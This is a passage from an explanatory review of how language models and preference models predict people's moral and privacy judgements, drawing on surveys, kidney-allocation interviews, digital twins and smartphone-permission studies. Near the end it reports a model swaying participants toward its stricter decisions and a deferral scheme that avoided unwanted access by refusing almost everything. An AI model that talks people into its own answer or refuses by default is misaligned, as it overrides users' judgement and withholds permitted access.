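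On another set of new questions, the two Claude models were clearly more accurate, with distances of 3.7% and 3.3% compared with 4.7% for Imam's model. This is some evidence that stronger general models do better on unfamiliar questions, although the published results may have been in the Claude models' training data.

### Surveillance, and questions newer than the model

*PrivacyReasoner* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts which privacy concerns a particular person will raise. It uses as a case study Apple's 2021 plan to have its devices check for child sexual abuse material, which set privacy against protection from crime. Many people feared that the plan would make surveillance normal, and Apple suspended it.

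The system summarises a person's past comments on Hacker News, a technical discussion site, as short statements about their experiences and attitudes. It then picks the statements relevant to a new topic and writes a comment the person might post. A second model checks the real and generated comments for 14 kinds of concern, such as invasive monitoring or lack of consent. Across discussions of many topics, the system had an average F1 score of 0.473. A simpler method that looked up the person's most similar past comments scored 0.449, and a model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.335. Most of the improvement came from using the person's past comments.

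The Apple discussion gave similar results. For 75 commenters, the three scores were 0.453, 0.435 and 0.330, and the first two differed by about as much as scores varied between runs. The system uses GPT-4o mini, which was released about three years after the August 2021 discussion, so its training data could have included the whole controversy. People who comment on a technical site are also a poor sample of the public. Even a perfect score would have shown only what those commenters worried about, not how many people thought the plan acceptable.

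Imam guards better against contamination, though not on this subject. One of his test sets contains 2,145 group results from surveys carried out after the release of the model he started from. His model had a distance of 4.6% on these, compared with 5.0% for the statistical method. But 85% of the results came from questions also used in earlier surveys, and simply assuming that each group would differ from the country in the same way as last time did better than both, at 4.1%. The Claude models did best, at 3.7% to 3.9%, but Imam gives no evidence that the surveys were also newer than those models.

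No previous survey would exist for a new surveillance law, and there might be no national figure for a model to start from. Imam also applied his model to the planned closure of part of a metro line, and the results suggest that lacking a starting figure could change a forecast a lot. When the model started from a standard estimate of how passengers react to delays, it predicted that 12% of those affected would change their behaviour. Without that estimate it predicted 45%, and its answers barely changed with the length of the delay. The closure has not happened yet, so neither forecast has been tested.

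## How well a model can predict one person's judgement

Errors that cancel out in a forecast for a population do not cancel out in a forecast for one person, so the forecaster needs information about that person. Some researchers use the person's earlier choices. Others give a language model an interview with the person, a set of their survey answers or a short statement of their attitudes.

### Weights learned from one person's choices

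Suppose Felix has chosen between pairs of surveillance measures that differ in how many attacks they prevent and how long the government stores everyone's records. A researcher can estimate how much weight he gives each feature as in the choice experiments described earlier, but using only his answers. The researcher can then use those weights to predict which measure he would choose from any new pair with the same two features.

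Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used such models to let a large public decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it cannot avoid a deadly accident. They had 18.25 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to a website called Moral Machine, or about 14 per person. Each comparison was between two accidents, described by features such as the number, age and health of the victims. In their model, the probability that a voter prefers accident *x* to accident *z* is

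Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*))

where *β* is the voter's list of weights. The dot means that each difference between the accidents is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the total into a probability. A total of zero gives 50%, and a total of one gives about 84%.

The voters' models are then meant to vote on accidents that no voter has seen. A car cannot consult a million models in a split second, so Noothigattu and colleagues average everyone's weights beforehand into a single model. They prove that plurality voting, the Borda count and other common voting rules would all accept the option with the highest expected utility in this averaged model.

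The agreement between voting rules doesn't show that the result matches what most voters prefer, because averaging the voters' models may already have favoured the minority's choice. Suppose two voters' models favour swerving by 0.2 units of utility, and a third favours staying on course by 1 unit. Swerving would win a vote by two to one, but the averaged model favours staying by 0.2. Careless, inconsistent answers also shrink a person's estimated weights, so a careless voter has less influence on the average unless the researchers rescale the weights first.

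In defence of such schemes, Noothigattu and colleagues quote an argument by Vincent Conitzer and his co-authors that combining many people's moral views may give better results than relying on any one person, because individual mistakes cancel out. This is plausible for mistakes that differ from person to person, but averaging would not remove a prejudice that most voters share.

### Choosing the next question

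Fourteen answers may not reveal much about someone's weights. A researcher can learn more from a few answers by using active learning, which means choosing each question based on the answers so far. If Felix's answers imply that his limit is between four and eight extra months of storage for each attack prevented, the researcher should next ask about six. His answer halves the range, and four such questions narrow it to a quarter of a month. But if his true limit is five months and he accepts six by mistake, a method that treats every answer as correct will search only between six and eight, and will never find his true limit.

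*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of active learning with asking questions at random. Using simulated people let the researchers control exactly how each one was unstable. The simulated people answered up to 50 questions, and the researchers tested the resulting models on 1,000 further pairs.

Some of the simulated people changed their weights partway through. With five features, the better, Bayesian method usually recovered. Even when the new weights were unrelated to the old ones, it overtook random questioning within about 20 questions of the change. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, active learning often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, because it relied on answers that no longer applied.

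Other simulated people gave noisy answers. The Bayesian method kept its advantage when people had fixed weights and made errors in close calls, but it lost nearly all of it when the weights varied from one question to the next. The kidney study described earlier could not distinguish these two kinds of noise, so it does not show whether active learning would have helped with those participants.

Active learning also helped less when the model had the wrong form. This happened when simulated people followed if-then rules, weighted one feature differently depending on another, or considered information that the model lacked.

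### Reasoning that a weighted sum misses

Real people seem to reason in some of these ways. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee, said which facts about patients were relevant, then chose between two patients in each of three pairs and explained their choices. Two of the pairs came from the earlier kidney study, in which people had often contradicted themselves. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one of these pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

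A weighted sum gives every extra year on the waiting list the same weight, but half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that don't work this way. Some considered waiting time important only once it reached about five years, because the researchers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. One participant cared whether a patient had dependants, but not whether there was one or two. Others thought dependants mattered only if they were young, so the weight of one feature depended on another.

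One participant put years of life first, and looked at dependants only when two patients would gain a similar number of years. Someone following this rule might treat any difference of less than five years as similar. In a hypothetical case, patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependants, B would gain 14 and has one, and C would gain 18 and has none. This person would choose A over B and B over C, because the gains are similar and the first patient in each pair has more dependants. But they would choose C over A, because C would gain eight more years. No method that gives each patient a single score can reproduce all three choices, whatever weights it uses. The person might still make the same three choices every day, so a model that treats the mismatch as random error could wrongly imply that their judgement is unstable.

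Four of the 20 participants changed their views during the interview. One had said that the hours a patient could work should not matter, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of some judgements, and several wanted more information. Many said that weighting the features came closest to describing what they did, but they could not give exact weights.

The interviews are good evidence that a weighted sum does not describe how some people reason. They don't show how much worse a weighted sum would predict those people's choices, because the researchers did not fit models to them. A weighted sum and a rule with thresholds may favour the same patient in most pairs. Participants may also have come up with their explanations afterwards to satisfy the interviewer. Keswani and colleagues argue that how a model reaches a decision matters even when it predicts accurately,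 because people may not trust a system that reasons very differently from them.

### What a language model gains from knowing the person

Language models can use both a person's earlier choices and their explanations to predict new choices. In *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar (2025) had several models predict how 561 people in the UK would choose between heating systems, insulation work and types of contract. The survey was unpublished, so the models could not have learned its results in training. A person's earlier choices were the most useful information to include in the prompt, while longer, more detailed prompts sometimes made predictions worse. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, was right 77% of the time on average, but Wang and colleagues consider the models' performance too poor for practical use. People made these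 choices in only one wave of the survey, so there is no retest to measure how consistent their own answers were.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) did include a retest. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. In the paper's November 2026 version, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 survey questions. It never saw the person's answer to the question it was predicting, and the researchers had removed questions that closely resembled those in the interview.

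| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, using a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

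Demographic details added only 1.1 percentage points to the accuracy of predicting the most common answer for everyone. Adding the interview and survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the rate at which people repeated their own answers on a retest. Training a different model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions raised the share to nearly four fifths. As with the kidney choices, a model could in principle score higher than the retest. If every question had two possible answers and everyone were equally consistent, predicting each person's usual answer would be about 88% accurate, so there is more room for improvement than the table suggests.

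Some of the gain came from finding answers in the interviews, which contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Much shorter interviews would probably have been enough for most purposes, because accuracy was still 67.1% after the researchers randomly removed 80% of the transcript. A conventional statistical method that used demographics and other survey answers, but no interview, reached 72.6%. But it needed other people's answers to the same question, which a forecaster would not have for a new surveillance law.

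Three of the researchers founded a company that develops such simulations, and two others have interests in similar companies. They say they designed the study and collected the data before founding the companies, but revised the paper afterwards.

### What the accuracy figures hide

A simulation can get most answers right and still misrepresent how a population's views vary. Park and colleagues found that when they built simulated people from demographic details, the spread of answers was only 70% as wide as among the real participants. The simulated people's ideology was also too closely tied to their other attitudes, with an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.26 among real people. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced both errors, raising the spread to 87% and lowering the correlation to 0.38. A researcher using such simulations to study attitudes to surveillance could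 find a partisan divide much wider than the real one.

Simulations of experiments had a similar problem. Across five published experiments, simulations based on demographics overestimated effect sizes by a median factor of 8.2, and those with the fullest information by a factor of 4.9. The simulations did better at ranking the five effects by size.

Knowing more about people did not improve predictions in the economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger or contribute to a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two occasions. The simulated people were too inclined to maximise their earnings.

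*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found the same excess of rationality in "digital twins", which are simulated respondents built from one person's earlier answers and other details. Compared with the people they imitated, twins from six models had average accuracies of 67.8% to 72.0% over 17 tasks. But when the researchers checked, for each question, whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers, most correlations were below 0.30. In about half of the tasks, the correlations were no better than chance.

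Digital twins' predictions can easily be highly accurate but only weakly correlated with people's actual answers. If 70% of people approve of a measure, twins that always approve will be right 70% of the time without distinguishing supporters from opponents. Such twins are unsuitable for deciding what a particular citizen would accept.

The twins also reproduced too few human biases. They showed between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects found in the human sample, depending on the model, and some models did not respond to framing. One task measured omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than harm caused by doing nothing. About 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine in this task, but in the five models with reported figures, fewer than 10% of the twins did. If a person's view of a search power depends on how it is worded, a twin that ignores the wording may predict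 that person's answers badly, even if its own answers seem more sensible.

Zhang and Ma also had twins answer questions from a survey conducted during the pandemic. Telling the models the date, or what was happening at the time, hardly changed their accuracy. This is a serious weakness if it applies to civil liberties, since people's willingness to give them up rose and fell with the danger. More detailed information about a person helped the twins predict answers to personality tests, especially when it was relevant to the traits being measured. Even then, the twins' answers did not relate to the underlying traits in the same way as people's answers do, so a twin's score and a person's score may not mean the same thing.

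### Whether a stated privacy attitude helps

One shortcut for predicting people's privacy decisions is to ask for their general attitude. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested this with smartphone permissions in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*. They asked 307 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to write a short statement about sharing personal information, then to decide whether various apps should have access to data and features such as their location, contacts or microphone. Two language models made the same 14,682 decisions, with and without the person's statement.

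Including people's written statements of their attitudes raised GPT-4o's agreement with their decisions from 66.5% to 70.4%, and Mistral Medium 3's from 67.4% to 69.9%. Refusing every request would have matched about 56% of decisions. The average gain was small, but agreement rose by as much as 55 percentage points for some people and fell by as much as 33 for others. Among the extreme cases, agreement rose most for people who had expressed strong views and acted on them. It fell for people who had either contradicted their statements or written balanced statements and made mixed decisions. Research on the privacy paradox would lead us to expect this gap between general attitudes and particular choices.

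Showing GPT-4o eight of the person's earlier decisions did not increase agreement further, although earlier choices had been the most useful information in the heating survey. That survey repeatedly varied a few features, while the permission requests came from different apps in different situations, so an earlier decision may have been less useful for predicting the next one.

When a model disagrees with a person, the model may sometimes have the better judgement. Groschupp and colleagues showed participants some of GPT-4o's decisions and its reasons for them. In 611 cases where a participant and the model had disagreed, participants sided with the model 49% of the time and kept their own view 42% of the time. They were much more likely to accept the model's decision when it was stricter than their own. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model was right or merely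 persuasive. They could have tested this by showing some participants equally fluent reasons for the opposite decision.

### New cases, new features and new conflicts

A correct prediction is more impressive the further the question is from the information the model already has. The easiest test is a new case with known features, such as asking Felix about a measure that stores records for 30 months and prevents eight attacks. Even here the prediction can be wrong if the amounts are far outside the range he has judged, because he may have a threshold that his earlier answers did not reveal.

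Felix's judgement is harder to predict if the measure has a new feature, such as cameras that recognise faces, because we can't infer from his weights for attacks and storage how he would weigh the cameras. A language model could still make an informed guess if he had mentioned cameras in an interview, or if people with similar views tend to dislike them.

The hardest judgements to predict are those in a new kind of conflict, where Felix must choose between values he has never had to weigh against each other. Someone could know how much privacy he would give up to prevent attacks without knowing how much freedom of movement he would give up to slow an epidemic. The table shows which kinds of prediction each study tested.

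| Study | Information about each person | What the model had to predict | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noothigattu and colleagues | About 14 choices between accidents | Choices between other accidents | The case |
| Keswani and colleagues, simulated people | Up to 50 choices | Other choices | The case; in some tests, the model also lacked a feature |
| Wang and colleagues | Earlier heating choices and other details | Other heating choices | The case |
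| Groschupp and colleagues | A general privacy statement | Decisions about particular apps | The case, and sometimes perhaps a feature |
| Zhang and Ma | Earlier answers and other details | Reasoning problems, personality items and views during the pandemic | Mostly features |
| Park and colleagues, survey | Interview and other answers | Withheld survey questions | Mostly features |
| Park and colleagues, games | Interview and survey answers | Choices between one's own money and other people's | Closest to a new conflict |

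More information about people brought no benefit in the games, which were the nearest thing to a new conflict. The interviews may not have helped because the situation was new, or because the games involved real money and what people say doesn't reliably predict what they do. A better test would be to interview people about terrorism and surveillance, ask them later about quarantine, and repeat the quarantine questions after two weeks. None of these studies tested whether a model could predict how much liberty a person would give up for security.

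### When the person's own answer wavers

Suppose a digital assistant controls access to Felix's location records, and the police ask for them while searching for a suspect. The assistant's model predicts that Felix would refuse. Felix agrees in the morning but refuses in the evening, although nothing relevant has changed.

One view is that the assistant should act on his average answer, or on a prediction built from many answers. If his answers vary because of slips or passing moods, the average or prediction is a better guide to what he usually wants than his latest answer. It also spares him repeated decisions, which people often make carelessly when there are too many. One of the kidney interviewees liked the idea of following a computer's answer without feeling guilty about it.

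But an average of Felix's answers may not represent anything he believes. He may agree when he thinks of the victim and refuse when he thinks of the police misusing the records, in which case "slightly against" leaves out both of his reasons. If he is like Ben, who considered neither of two policies better, the average implies a ranking he doesn't hold. And if he has really changed his mind, the average will mostly reflect his old answers.

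Asking Felix again avoids some of these problems, because he can correct a slip and explain what his answer depends on. The kidney interviews suggest that such a conversation can also change people's views, which Keswani and colleagues think may be desirable if it leads to a better account of what people finally prefer. But every extra question takes time, and the way an assistant asks can lead people to give the answer it predicted. If half of the people who disagree with a model change their minds after reading its reasons, their agreement is weak evidence that the model had predicted their judgement accurately. The assistant should at least ask before revealing its prediction.

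The assistant could instead leave the decision to a human whenever the model is uncertain. This was popular among the kidney interviewees, 17 of whom wanted AI used cautiously and with substantial human oversight. It suits irreversible decisions, such as handing over records, but a car with failed brakes can't wait for a human to decide. Returning the decision to Felix also does not stop him wavering, and giving it to an official would replace his judgement with someone else's.

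Deferring does not necessarily make the remaining decisions more accurate either. In one setting that Groschupp and colleagues tested, the model granted access only when it was completely confident, refused whenever refusal was more likely to be the user's answer, and left the rest to the user. It decided 64% of requests and never granted access that the user had refused, but it still agreed with users only about 70% of the time, the same as without deferral. The published figures imply that about 65% of the model's decisions without deferral were refusals, so it seems to have avoided unwanted access by granting almost none. Always refusing may be a sensible default when an app requests someone's contacts, but in Felix's case it could protect his privacy while leaving the suspect free to harm someone else.

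The best response therefore depends partly on why the person wavers and on who would be harmed by a wrong decision. If Felix considers two privacy settings almost equally good and only his own data is at stake, acting on his average answer will do him little harm. But a choice he finds close may determine whether a kidney patient lives, or whether someone the police wrongly suspect stays free. Those people have a stronger claim to a decision that somebody has to justify, and that they can challenge, than to an accurate forecast of what Felix would have said.
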